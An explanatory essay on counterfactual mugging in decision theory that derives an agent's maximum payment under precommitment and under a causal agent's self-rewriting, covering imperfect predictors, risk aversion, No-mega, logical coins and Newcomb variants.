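# Precommitment and Reflective Consistency as Guides to Betting Prices in Counterfactual Mugging

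## The problem and what its price means

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose given their beliefs and aims. An agent learns that she has lost a coin toss she knew nothing about. The being who tossed the coin asks her for money and tells her that it would have paid her far more if she had won, provided she is someone who pays when she loses. Paying now brings her nothing, but she would have gladly accepted the arrangement if someone had offered it before the toss. Decision theorists disagree about whether that gives her a reason to pay.

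Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the standard version. Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's choices and never lies, has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. Omega can predict how she would respond to the request even if it never asks. The agent knows all this and knows that her answer will change nothing else.

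Nesov added conditions that close off the easy reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so the $100 cannot be an investment in a later round. Nor can she console herself with the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality: the coin is deterministic, and in nearly all branches it lands tails. She has had no opportunity for precommitment either, that is, for binding herself, before she knew how the coin fell, to an act she might later not want to perform. With advance notice she could have signed a contract with a third party and agreed to forfeit $1,000 if she ever refused Omega. She first hears of the game when the coin is already on the ground. (A commenter under the post pointed to an earlier version by Joshua Von Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007.)

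In Nesov's calculation, before the coin is tossed, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After it lands tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. The two calculations use the same payoffs and differ only in the probability of heads, which falls from one half to zero.

### From a yes or no to a price

We learn more from asking for the agent's maximum price than from asking whether she should pay $100, because with a prize a hundred times the payment, quite different lines of reasoning can lead to the same yes. Let *R* be the prize, *h* the probability of heads, and *c* the payment Omega demands on tails; Nesov's case has *R* = $10,000, *h* = 1/2 and *c* = $100. The agent's maximum price is the value of *c* at which she is indifferent between paying and refusing. She pays any smaller demand and refuses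 any larger one. Of two people who would both pay $100, one might also pay $6,000 while the other refuses, and their maximum prices would differ accordingly. An agent whose maximum price is zero refuses every demand, whatever the prize.

We assume the agent's utility is linear in money, so each further dollar is worth as much to her as the last. Otherwise, an agent who dreaded losses might turn down the bet even in advance, for reasons unrelated to the puzzle. Heads is always the prize side of the coin.

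### Acts, policies and updating

An act is a single thing the agent can do in her situation, here paying or refusing once Omega has asked. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* sets out the usual framework. A state describes how things stand outside the agent's control, and an act and a state together determine an outcome. An act's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The rival theories agree that the agent should maximise expected utility but, as Barnett explains, they differ over what she should hold fixed when comparing her acts.

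A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation she might face. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines it as a map from observations to actions. Omega's request is the only observation in the mugging that calls for a choice, so only two policies matter: pay if asked, and refuse if asked. The act of paying happens only on tails, but the policy of paying if asked also has a consequence on heads, because Omega predicts it and pays out accordingly.

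Updating means replacing a claim's earlier probability (the prior) with its probability given what one has since learned. Omega makes its request only if the coin lands tails, so the probability of a request given heads is zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads given a request is also zero, whatever the prior for heads, as long as tails was possible.

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, given what one now believes. On evidential decision theory one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put the two in a common form by separating out the factors *K* on which the act has no causal influence. In the mugging these are the fall of the coin and Omega's prediction, and once they and the act are given, so is the outcome.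 Writing *u* for the utility of that outcome, the formulas reduce to:

Evidential value of act *A* = sum over all *K* of Pr(*K* | *A*) × *u*(*K*, *A*)

Causal value of act *A* = sum over all *K* of Pr(*K*) × *u*(*K*, *A*)

Evidential and causal agents disagree only about the first factor. An evidential agent weighs each *K* by its probability given that she does *A*. A causal agent uses the unconditional probability of *K* for every act, since nothing she does now can alter *K*. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the evidential agent looks for the auspicious act and the causal agent looks for the efficacious one.

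Updateless decision theory is the view that one should follow the policy that was best by one's prior probabilities, even after learning more. It goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to five months after Nesov's post. An updateless agent who sees the coin land tails uses that observation to find out which part of her policy applies, but not to re-evaluate the policies. Dai wrote the mugging as a small computer program in which the agent starts with $100 and Omega asks for money on heads and rewards her on tails, the reverse of Nesov's arrangement. If she gives when asked, she ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If she refuses, she ends with $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, the same as Nesov's figure, so she pays.

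### Why an agent who updates sets the price at zero

Let *q* be the agent's probability that Omega predicts she will pay. Omega can make this prediction on tails too, although no payout depends on it then, so there are four possible combinations of coin and prediction.

| Coin and prediction | Result if she is a payer | Result if she is a refuser | Probability before the toss | Probability once Omega asks |
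|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Omega predicts paying | *R* | *R* | *hq* | 0 |
| Heads, Omega predicts refusing | 0 | 0 | *h*(1 − *q*) | 0 |
| Tails, Omega predicts paying | −*c* | 0 | (1 − *h*)*q* | *q* |
| Tails, Omega predicts refusing | −*c* | 0 | (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*) | 1 − *q* |

Omega's request removes both heads rows, so no remaining entry contains *R*. A causal agent then values paying at *q* × (−*c*) + (1 − *q*) × (−*c*), which is −*c*, and values refusing at 0. She is indifferent only when *c* = 0.

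An evidential agent uses a different *q* for each act, because whether she supposes that she pays or that she refuses, she is nearly certain that Omega predicted that act. But in the two remaining rows, the prediction doesn't affect what she gets, so paying comes to −*c* and refusing to 0 whatever probabilities she uses. Her price is therefore also zero, whatever the values of *R* and *h*.

The two agents reach zero for different reasons, as we can see by undoing the update and using the probabilities from before the toss. Take Nesov's figures and an infallible Omega. The evidential agent now values being a payer at $4,950 and being a refuser at nothing, so only the update stopped her from paying. abramdemski and JoshuaFox, in *Updateless Decision Theory*, obtain an early form of the updateless theory by deleting the observations from the evidential formula. The causal agent still refuses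 without the update, provided Omega has already made its prediction. She gives the prize the same chance, *hq*, whether she pays or not, so she still sees being a payer as an expected loss of $50. An argument against updating is therefore not enough to make a causal agent pay. We must also show that the prediction somehow depends on her choice, or move her choice to a time before Omega made the prediction.

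The zero price depends on the agent being certain that she is not a simulation. If Omega predicts by running a detailed simulation of her, the simulated copy would face what seems to be the same request, and the agent could not tell whether she was the copy or the original. If she is the copy, paying causes Omega to give the prize to the original, and even a causal agent must count that as a benefit if she cares about the original's money. abramdemski and JoshuaFox therefore restrict the result to agents who assign no probability to being in the simulation. They add that agents who think they might be simulated can reach the updateless conclusion on causal or evidential grounds.

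*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game that doesn't require a being as odd as Omega. Alice draws a card that is either High or Low and may show it to her opponent, who knows how she thinks. He estimates the chance that the card is High, and the higher his estimate, the more she loses. If she draws Low, she does better in that hand by showing the card. But if she would always show a Low card, her opponent can infer that a hidden card is High. Hiding a Low card therefore makes her lose more in the current hand and helps her only in the case where she drew High.

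### How this differs from Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which causal and evidential agents disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that she would take both. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty when she chooses.

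Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice it is predicting. An evidential agent values the opaque box alone at $990,000 and both boxes at $11,000, so she takes only the opaque box. A causal agent takes both, because she thinks her choice doesn't change the probability that the million is there, and the transparent box adds $1,000 in every case. We can also express this difference as a price. The evidential agent would leave up to $980,000 in the transparent box, while the causal agent would leave nothing.

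Causal and evidential decision theory give the same price in counterfactual mugging. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box is evidence that it actually contains a million dollars, which the agent can spend. In the mugging, paying Omega is evidence only that the agent would have received $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. Since she knows it didn't, this evidence has no value to her if she counts only the outcomes she still thinks possible.

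Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a variant, Optional Newcomb, that is closer to the mugging. The experimenters will tell the agent what is in the opaque box before she chooses, unless she pays them $1 to keep quiet. An evidential agent who knows the contents takes both boxes, whatever the contents are, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about them. She and the predictor can both foresee this, so she pays the dollar to stay ignorant. In the mugging, nobody offers her that chance, and she already knows that there is no prize by the time Omega speaks.

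This also weakens the most familiar argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, which is that people who do so fare better (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Among the people whom Omega asks for $100, those who refuse end up $100 richer than those who pay. Payers do better only if we also count the people whose coins landed heads, and an agent facing the request knows that hers landed tails.

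### Two ways of asking for a price

The causal and evidential agents who refuse Omega would both have agreed to pay if asked early enough. abramdemski and JoshuaFox treat this as a failure of dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if she still prefers her earlier plan when the time comes to act. The agents who refuse may also lack reflective consistency, which means that an agent who could rewrite her own way of deciding would keep it. Each property suggests a way to reach a price above zero.

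One can define the agent's price as the largest payment she would have committed to before the toss, when heads still had probability *h*. She need not have actually made this commitment.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent who could rewrite herself at a given time *t* would become an agent who from then on does whatever she would have chosen by causal reasoning at *t*. Her price then depends on whether Omega makes its prediction before or after *t*.

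Both questions apply only to someone who existed early enough to make the commitment or undergo the rewriting. Nesov's agent qualifies because she was alive before the toss and just didn't know how it would land. Meacham's cohesive decision theory also depends on an earlier self. Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it as doing what you would have wanted to bind yourself to do at the beginning of your life. *Embedded Agency* goes further, arguing that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. In Nick Bostrom's incubator, a coin toss decides whether one person or two come into existence, so none of those people had an earlier self.

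## Setting the price by asking what one would have committed to

Before the toss, an agent could have committed to paying if asked or to refusing if asked. The most she would have committed to pay is the amount at which these two policies have the same expected value, given the probabilities she had then.

Soares and Fallenstein find people reasoning this way about a related blackmail problem. People compare an agent built always to pay the blackmailer with one built never to pay, and they ignore what the agent has observed when the demand arrives.

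We assume the agent would have committed before Omega's prediction, since a causal agent sees no use in committing after it. Here we ask only what the price would be, not whether a commitment she never made gives her any reason to pay.

### A perfect predictor

If Omega never errs, a payer receives *R* on heads and loses *c* on tails, while a refuser gets nothing either way:

Pay if asked: *hR* − (1 − *h*)*c*

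Refuse if asked: 0

The two are equal when

*c* = *hR* / (1 − *h*)

The price is therefore the prize multiplied by the odds of heads. For a prize of $10,000, it is $10,000 if the coin is fair, $3,333 if the probability of heads is one quarter, and $30,000 if the probability is three quarters. The agent would agree in advance to pay the $100 demanded even if heads had only a 1% chance, because her price would still be $101.

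This is the price for someone who can bind herself completely. The contract that Nesov suggested in *Counterfactual Mugging* has a $1,000 penalty, which is enough to make her pay $100. If Omega demanded $9,000, she would rather break the contract and lose the $1,000. Omega would foresee this and withhold the prize, so she needs a larger penalty for larger demands.

The formula also applies to Alice's card game in *Embedded Agency*. High and Low are equally likely, and she loses *p*² dollars, where *p* is the probability her opponent Bob gives to High. If she shows every Low card, she loses nothing on Low and $1 on High, an average of 50 cents. If she visibly commits to never showing her card, *p* stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Hiding her card therefore costs her 25 cents on Low but saves her 75 cents on High. Because the two cards are equally likely, she would have committed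 to paying up to 75 cents on Low for that saving.

### An imperfect predictor

Let *q* now be the probability that Omega predicts correctly, and suppose it is the same for payers and refusers. On heads, a payer gets the prize with probability *q*. A refuser gets it with probability 1 − *q*, because Omega sometimes mistakes her for a payer.

Pay if asked: *hqR* − (1 − *h*)*c*

Refuse if asked: *h*(1 − *q*)*R*

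Setting these equal gives

*c* = *h*(2*q* − 1)*R* / (1 − *h*)

With a fair coin and a $10,000 prize, the price is $10,000 at *q* = 1, $8,000 at *q* = 0.9, $100 at *q* = 0.505 and zero at *q* = 0.5. So an agent who would have committed to paying $100 to an infallible Omega would also have committed to paying it to a predictor barely better than guesswork.

The factor 2*q* − 1 can be read as the probability that the predictor knows the answer. A predictor with accuracy *q* does as well as one that knows the answer with that probability and otherwise guesses at random. When it guesses, payers and refusers have the same chance of the prize, so the agent's policy affects that chance only when the predictor knows the answer.

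*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) constructs a predictor of this kind for Newcomb's problem. The predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. It is right 75% of the time. Judged beforehand, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000. Taking one box raises the chance that the opaque box is full by 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, so the million-dollar prize contributes only half its value to the difference between the policies.

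The same factor appears in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which tests learning agents on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the other. The best policy changes from taking two boxes to taking one when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.55. At that accuracy the factor is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1, and 0.1 × $10 equals the $1 that the agent gives up by taking only one box.

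If Omega is better at recognising payers than refusers, we replace 2*q* − 1 with the probability that it predicts payment from a payer, minus the probability that it predicts payment from a refuser. This difference can be small even when the predictor is usually right. If nine people in ten pay, a predictor that always predicts payment is right 90% of the time, but the agent's price is zero because she would get the prize even if she were a refuser. If the predictor were instead 90% accurate about each group, her price would be $8,000.

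### Aversion to risk

So far the agent's utility has been linear in money. Now suppose instead that it is the logarithm of her wealth, so that each further dollar is worth less to her the more she already has. She owns $20,000, the coin is fair and Omega is infallible. As a refuser she keeps her $20,000 whatever happens. As a payer she ends with $30,000 on heads and $20,000 − *c* on tails, and she is indifferent when

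½ ln(30,000) + ½ ln(20,000 − *c*) = ln(20,000)

This holds when 30,000 × (20,000 − *c*) = 20,000², which leaves her with about $13,333 on tails. Her price is therefore about $6,667, a third lower than with linear utility.

The reduction depends on the size of the bet relative to her wealth. If she had $1,000,000, her price would be $9,901, and if she had $1,000, it would be $909. She would refuse in advance to pay $100 only if she owned about $101 or less. Nesov explained in a discussion under MBlume's *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) that he made the prize so much larger than the payment because money and utility are not the same thing.

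### Which predictors to expect

All these prices assume that no other being cares whether the agent would pay Omega. Caspian, a commenter under Nesov's original post, imagined one that does. No-mega is as trustworthy as Omega, and it predicts what the agent would have done if she had never met No-mega and Omega had asked her for $100. No-mega gives her $10,000 if she would have refused and nothing if she would have paid. She has no choice to make when it appears.

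Caspian then put the two beings in a box with a number *p* written on it. When the agent opens the box, No-mega comes out with probability *p*. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses a fair coin and plays the usual game. The agent may commit before opening the box. We assume both beings predict perfectly.

Pay if asked: (1 − *p*)(½*R* − ½*c*)

Refuse if asked: *pR*

The payment at which these are equal is

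*c* = *R*(1 − 3*p*) / (1 − *p*)

| Probability of No-mega | Maximum price when *R* = $10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 |
| 0.1 | $7,778 |
| 0.2 | $5,000 |
| 0.3 | $1,429 |
| 1/3 | $0 |

The price reaches zero when No-mega is only half as likely as Omega, because No-mega rewards refusers every time it appears, while Omega rewards payers only when the coin lands heads. Another commenter calculated that in Caspian's box, with a prize of 10 and a payment of 1, the agent should commit to paying only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%. With Nesov's $10,000 and $100, the limit is 99/299, or about 33%.

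One reply to Caspian was that Omega's existence is given in the problem. Once Omega has appeared, the agent is practically certain that it exists, while No-mega remains as unlikely as before. But this reply seems to rely on updating on Omega's appearance. Another commenter objected that an updateless agent is supposed to judge her policies by the probabilities she had before Omega or No-mega appeared, and by those probabilities No-mega might be as likely as Omega.

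The reply to this objection was that an updateless agent can still act differently in different situations. She only has to decide what to do on meeting Omega, and her prior should make an ordinary meeting with Omega much more likely than one in which No-mega is also watching. The commenter who had raised the objection then noticed that No-mega can reward or punish her policy towards Omega even in worlds where Omega doesn't exist, so it isn't enough to count the worlds in which she meets Omega. This led to the calculation with 9/29.

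Another reply used symmetry. For every No-mega there could be an opposite being that rewards people who would pay Omega, and the agent has no obvious reason to think either is more likely. If the two are equally likely and offer the same prize, they add the same amount to the expected value of each policy, and her price goes back to $10,000. But she needs a reason to give them equal probabilities, and being able to describe both beings isn't one.

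One answer in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a discussion of updateless decision theory, was that thought experiments normally stipulate the agent's prior. An agent with a broad prior over many possible worlds would pay only because she considers muggers like Omega more likely than beings like No-mega. The $10,000 price therefore depends on a prior in which nobody rewards refusers, or in which the other beings cancel out.

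### How far back to stand

The agent also needs a value for *h*. For a fair coin, *h* is one half at any time before the toss, so it doesn't matter whether we imagine her committing a minute or a decade earlier. MBlume replaced the coin with an urn that contains either a red or a blue marble. Omega looks into the urn and asks the agent to pay if the marble is blue. If the marble is red, Omega rewards her only if she would have paid on blue.

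The marble's colour was settled long ago. The agent has spent years investigating it, and her probability of red has risen and fallen over that time. Unknown to her, other people have been running a prediction market on the colour, and Omega now shows her a chart of the prices. MBlume set both the prize and the payment at 1,000 units of utility, so committing to pay is worthwhile only if the probability of red is above one half. She would have accepted the bet at some times in her life and declined it at others. With our prize of $10,000, she would have committed to paying up to $4,286 when her probability of red was 0.3, and up to $40,000 when it was 0.8.

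Some commenters thought she should use her current probability, based on all her evidence. This again gives a price of zero, because she knows the marble is blue by the time Omega asks for the payment.

Nesov answered that a marble already in an urn is just as random as a coin toss to someone who doesn't know its colour. He thought the difficulty was deciding which information the agent may use, and that it clearly may not use what it learns by looking into the urn after Omega has named the colour. He compared the problem to hindsight bias in legal practice, where someone who knows what happened has to judge how likely it was beforehand.

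Part of this difficulty goes away if the agent's early commitment can take later evidence into account. Suppose she starts by giving red a probability of one half. She then finds evidence that is three times as likely if the marble is blue as if it is red, which lowers her probability of red to one quarter. At the start she could have committed to a separate price for each body of evidence she might find. The price for this one depends on how Omega makes its prediction when the marble is red:

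- Omega might keep the agent's evidence as it is and ask what she would do if it told her the marble was blue. Her early commitment to pay on this evidence is then worthwhile up to $3,333, the price we get from a probability of one quarter.
- Omega might instead work out what evidence a blue marble would have produced, and ask what she would do with that. The chance that it considers any particular evidence is then the same as the chance that she would really find it with a blue marble. The evidence cancels out of the calculation, and her price is $10,000, as it was at the start.

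MBlume's description fits either kind of Omega. Once we know which one the agent faces, an early commitment can allow for everything she will learn afterwards. She still needs a starting probability, which the procedure does not supply.

### Logical coins

An earlier standpoint is harder to choose when the coin is a mathematical fact. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the toss with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega has found that the digit is 8, which is even, and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to someone who would have given it $100 on learning that the digit was even.

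An agent who hasn't calculated the digit is logically uncertain about it, even though the answer follows from things she already knows. She might reasonably assign a probability of one half each to odd and even, which leads to a price of $10,000. But the digit could never have been odd in the way a coin could have landed heads. Nesov aimed to show that this difference doesn't matter to the decision.

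Nesov explained how Omega could make its prediction by treating the agent as a computer program. The next digit, the 10,001st, is 5, which is odd. The program contains a step that calculates whether the digit is odd. Omega replaces the result with "false" and sees whether the altered program pays. A program that pays only when the digit is odd will not pay after this change, so it gets no prize. Nesov argued that we do the same with an ordinary coin when we ask what someone would have done had it landed the other way. He also suggested treating the digit's position as random, so that Omega's choice of the 10,000th digit over the 10,001st would serve as the coin toss.

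A commenter asked what Omega should do if the "coin" were the evenness of 0, or of 1. So much of what the agent knows depends on such facts that there seems to be no objective answer to what she would do if 1 were even, and any prediction would depend on Omega's programming. The commenter argued that no decision theory would pass if we required reflective consistency in such problems too. But the commenter saw no such difficulty if Omega predicts only what the agent would do after being *told* that the digit was even, because Omega could run her program with that message as input.

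*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers an agent who can't calculate the digit now but will be able to when Omega asks. The argument treats precommitment as the task of writing a successor:

1. An AI has to write a program that will face Omega. The AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, but the program will be able to, and the AI receives whatever the program wins or loses.
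2. Only one thing about the program matters here, which is whether it pays when Omega asks.
3. Choosing that it pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
4. An AI that gives each possibility one half should accept the bet, and so should write a program that pays.

The program then still has to pay after proving that the digit is even, when this is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If it reconsidered then, its price would be zero instead of the $10,000 its programmer would have chosen. The post tentatively concludes that an updateless agent needs a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical claims that she keeps using after she has proved or refuted them. This startled the post's author, because it means caring about what happens in logically impossible worlds.

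One commenter supported treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, using the example of an ordinary fact written down inside a safe whose combination can be found only by solving a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe is then nearly equivalent to not knowing the solution. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that an updateless agent learns only which of the possible worlds she is in when she sees a coin toss, but learns something about which worlds are possible when she sees a proof about pi. She may therefore have reason to value the whole policy differently after seeing the proof, and this commenter tentatively concluded that she shouldn't pay.

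The discussion also identified a limit to imagining an earlier commitment. If the coin were as simple as the claim that 1 ≠ 1, even the earlier agent would have known the answer and would never have committed to paying. On this view, a logical coin has to be harder to work out than the agent's own policy. The price formula gives the same result, because if she was never uncertain, *h* was always zero for the prize side, and so was her price. But for the millionth digit of pi, her price depends on how much she could calculate at the time we choose for the commitment.

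*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) proposes a way to give an agent such a prior without making her ignore mathematics. The agent assigns weights to several mathematical theories, some of which may be inconsistent, such as ordinary arithmetic plus the claim that the billionth digit of pi is even. To evaluate an option, she considers randomly chosen proofs from these theories and looks at the payoffs they derive from the assumption that she takes it.

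An agent who gave equal weight to odd and even might foolishly accept a straight bet on the digit at favourable odds when she could have calculated the digit first. In the notes, she avoids this by choosing a program to run instead of choosing an answer. In a straight bet, a program that calculates the digit and accepts only if it will win does well under both theories. In the mugging, calculating the digit and refusing to pay when it is even loses her the prize under the theory that it is odd. So she calculates in the straight bet and pays in the mugging. The most she will pay still depends on the weights she gives the theories, which the proposal takes as given.

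*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a problem for an agent who never revises her prior. A week after she pays, Omega returns and asks for the money again, based on the same coin toss. Her prior probability of heads is still one half, so the calculation supports paying again every week that Omega returns. In the comments, one of the originators of open-minded UDT said that an agent could revise her prior by becoming aware of possibilities she had never considered, or by thinking further about how to choose a prior. An agent who had never imagined No-mega could then lower her price on hearing of it, even though she could not have included it in any earlier commitment.

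## Setting the price by asking how a causal agent would rewrite itself

An agent can imagine having committed at any earlier time, but a causal agent who rewrites herself must do so at a particular time *t*. She can use only what she knows at *t* and can affect only what comes later. Self-rewriting gives the same price as an earlier commitment in some muggings but not in others.

A causal agent who thinks she may meet Omega has a reason to rewrite herself, because she is neither dynamically nor reflectively consistent. Suppose Omega will make its prediction tomorrow and toss the coin the day after. She is dynamically inconsistent because today she prefers the plan of paying $100 if asked, which is worth $4,950 to her, but after tails she will prefer to refuse. She is reflectively inconsistent because already today she would rather become someone who pays. She can foresee that if she stays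 as she is, she will refuse, Omega will predict this, and she will get nothing. Even if she gives Omega only one chance in a thousand of turning up, the change is worth $4.95.

An agent can have one kind of consistency without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows evidential decision theory. A causal agent with no other choices to make would never change her mind about an act, but she would still rewrite herself to get the money. Yudkowsky and Soares don't count such cases against a theory, since someone could pay people to abandon any theory. They compare theories only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, though they admit they have no formal definition of fairness. Counterfactual mugging seems fair, because Omega cares only whether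 the agent would pay, not how she decides.

### Choosing a successor

At time *t*, a causal agent treats her choice of successor like any other choice and compares the causal effects of the options. Soares and Fallenstein show how much depends on the timing with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with nothing. The agent goes through four steps:

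1. She has a chance to rewrite herself.
2. Someone makes an exact copy of her.
3. She and the copy each have a chance to rewrite themselves.
4. They play the game against each other.

At step 1, a causal agent rewrites herself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and she will get 2 instead of 1. If she misses this chance, she doesn't rewrite herself at step 3. The copy is separate by then, so the change wouldn't affect what it does, even though the two are identical and will certainly make the same choice. She wants the same things at both steps, but rewriting herself influences the copy only at step 1.

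In the mugging, Omega's prediction takes the place of the copying. Suppose Omega never errs and the agent can write a successor who either pays *c* when asked or refuses. If Omega examines the successor after *t*, writing one who pays causes Omega to predict payment. The price is then *hR*/(1 − *h*), the same as for an earlier commitment.

Now suppose Omega made its prediction before *t*. Nothing the agent writes can change that prediction, so both successors have the same chance of the prize. The one that pays also loses *c* on tails, so the agent's price is zero.

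Decision theorists often call the rewritten agent "son of CDT", after causal decision theory (CDT). Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT* describes the moment the old agent outputs the new agent's code as having "magical significance" for the new agent. In Newcomb's problem, the new agent takes only the opaque box if Omega examined the new agent rather than the old one.

A prediction made after *t* can also count as earlier than *t*. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who obtains an artificial agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that she will pay. The agent can rewrite herself after he has taken the code but before he decides whether to release the virus. The researcher allows for this by working out from the old code whether she will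 rewrite herself.

As a causal agent, she would not rewrite herself to refuse, even though the researcher leaves refusers alone, because she thinks the rewrite can't affect what he finds in her old code. If he is going to blackmail her anyway, she would rather pay $100 million than refuse and lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that she might even pay $49 million to avoid being changed into someone who refuses.

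The same applies to Omega. The agent's price is zero if Omega scans her in March, she rewrites herself in April, and Omega works out its prediction in May from the March scan. We therefore use "the date of a prediction" to mean the date of the information about the agent that Omega uses.

### When the agent cannot date the prediction

The successor may have no way of finding out when Omega examined her. Let *r* be the agent's probability at *t* that the prediction will come after *t*, and suppose the date has nothing to do with how the coin lands. If the prediction comes later, only a payer can win the prize. If it came earlier, both successors have the same chance *s* on heads:

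Write a payer: *h*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*s*]*R* − (1 − *h*)*c*

Write a refuser: *h*(1 − *r*)*sR*

The terms containing *s* cancel when we set these equal, which leaves

*c* = *r* × *hR* / (1 − *h*)

With a fair coin, a $10,000 prize and *r* = 0.25, the price is $2,500. The successor pays any demand below that, even though three quarters of the predictions she might face were made before the rewrite. She would pay Nesov's $100 as long as *r* was above 1%. If Omega makes mistakes, we also multiply by the factor 2*q* − 1 from the commitment price, so an Omega that is 90% accurate lowers the price to $2,000.

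If the successor could find out when the prediction was made, she would pay up to $10,000 if it was made after *t* and nothing if it was made before. The agent at *t* would therefore spend some money to make sure her successor could find out. If Omega demands $100 and *r* is 0.25, writing a successor who pays without knowing the date is worth $1,200 more than writing one who refuses. Writing one who pays only for predictions made after *t* is worth $1,237.50 more than writing one who refuses, so knowing the date is worth $37.50. If Omega demands $6,000, the agent wouldn't write a successor who pays without knowing the date, but writing one who pays only for predictions made after *t* would be worth $500.

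She also loses money by delaying. Suppose Omega examines each person once, on a random day in a forty-year period, and plays the game after the period ends. An agent who rewrites herself ten years into the period has *r* = 0.75 and a price of $7,500. If she waits until thirty years have passed, her price is $2,500. Each day she waits, it becomes more likely that Omega has already made its prediction, which her rewriting can't affect.

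Nesov described this process in a comment under Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021). He suggested thinking of a causal agent as caring only about events in her causal future, so that she loses part of her values as time passes. Rewriting herself stops further loss but doesn't restore the values she has already lost, because she no longer wants them back.

So reflective consistency doesn't determine the price. The agent who rewrote herself after ten years and the one who waited thirty both still judge their options by the causal relations that held when they rewrote themselves. Neither expects to gain from another change, yet one would pay three times as much as the other, even when they face the same Omega with the same coin and prize.

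### Where the two questions give different prices

The commitment question is about the agent before the toss, the prediction and any news about either, while the rewriting question is about her at *t*. The table compares the two prices for a fair coin, a $10,000 prize and an infallible Omega.

| How things stand at *t* | Price from an earlier commitment | Price from rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Omega has neither tossed the coin nor predicted | $10,000 | $10,000 |
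| Omega has tossed the coin but not predicted; she doesn't know the result | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Omega has predicted but not tossed the coin | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega has not predicted; she knows the coin landed tails | $10,000 | $0 |
| She doesn't know the result, and there is one chance in four that Omega has yet to predict | $10,000 | $2,500 |

The date of the toss doesn't matter in itself. Even if the coin landed a year before the agent rewrites herself, she still gives heads a probability of one half as long as she hasn't learned the result. Rewriting herself earns her money only if it influences the prediction, so the prediction, unlike the toss, has to come afterwards.

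Once she knows the coin landed tails, she has no reason to write a payer, even if Omega will examine her tomorrow. The payer would cause Omega to make a favourable prediction, but on tails that prediction earns nothing. Partial evidence also changes the price. If evidence she gets by *t* raises her probability of heads to three quarters, she will write a successor who pays up to $30,000, although if she had committed to a single price before getting it, she would have chosen $10,000. The rewriting price can therefore be higher or lower than the commitment price.

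In Nesov's case, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. If she asks at that moment how she should rewrite herself, the answer is always to become an agent who refuses to pay. To get a price above zero, we have to imagine that she rewrote herself earlier, and specify the time *t* when she did so. For an artificial agent, *t* might be the first moment she could change her own code. Most people have never been able to rewrite themselves in this way, so for them both the date and the commitment are hypothetical.

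### Whether rewriting repairs a causal agent

Suppose one Omega examines the agent on Monday, she rewrites herself on Tuesday, and a second Omega examines her on Wednesday. Both predict her actions perfectly, including the rewriting. The rewritten agent will pay the second Omega up to $10,000 if the coin lands tails, and will collect the prize if it lands heads. She will pay the first Omega nothing, so it will never give her a prize. The two Omegas offer the same terms, and critics of causal decision theory think an agent who treats them differently hasn't fixed what was wrong with her.

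One of Carlsmith's commenters imagined two causal theorists, Alice and Bob, who have just heard of Newcomb's problem. They commit at once to taking one box, in case they ever face it. They then look for a commitment that would cover every problem of the same kind, and arrive at a strategy much like updateless or functional decision theory without ever doubting that the causal view is right. Another commenter, dxu, replied that this wouldn't work for predictions made before their conversation. Alice and Bob would still take both boxes in those cases, even if Omega had foreseen how the conversation would end. On dxu's view, a causal agent starts with assumptions that prevent her from ever fully correcting herself.

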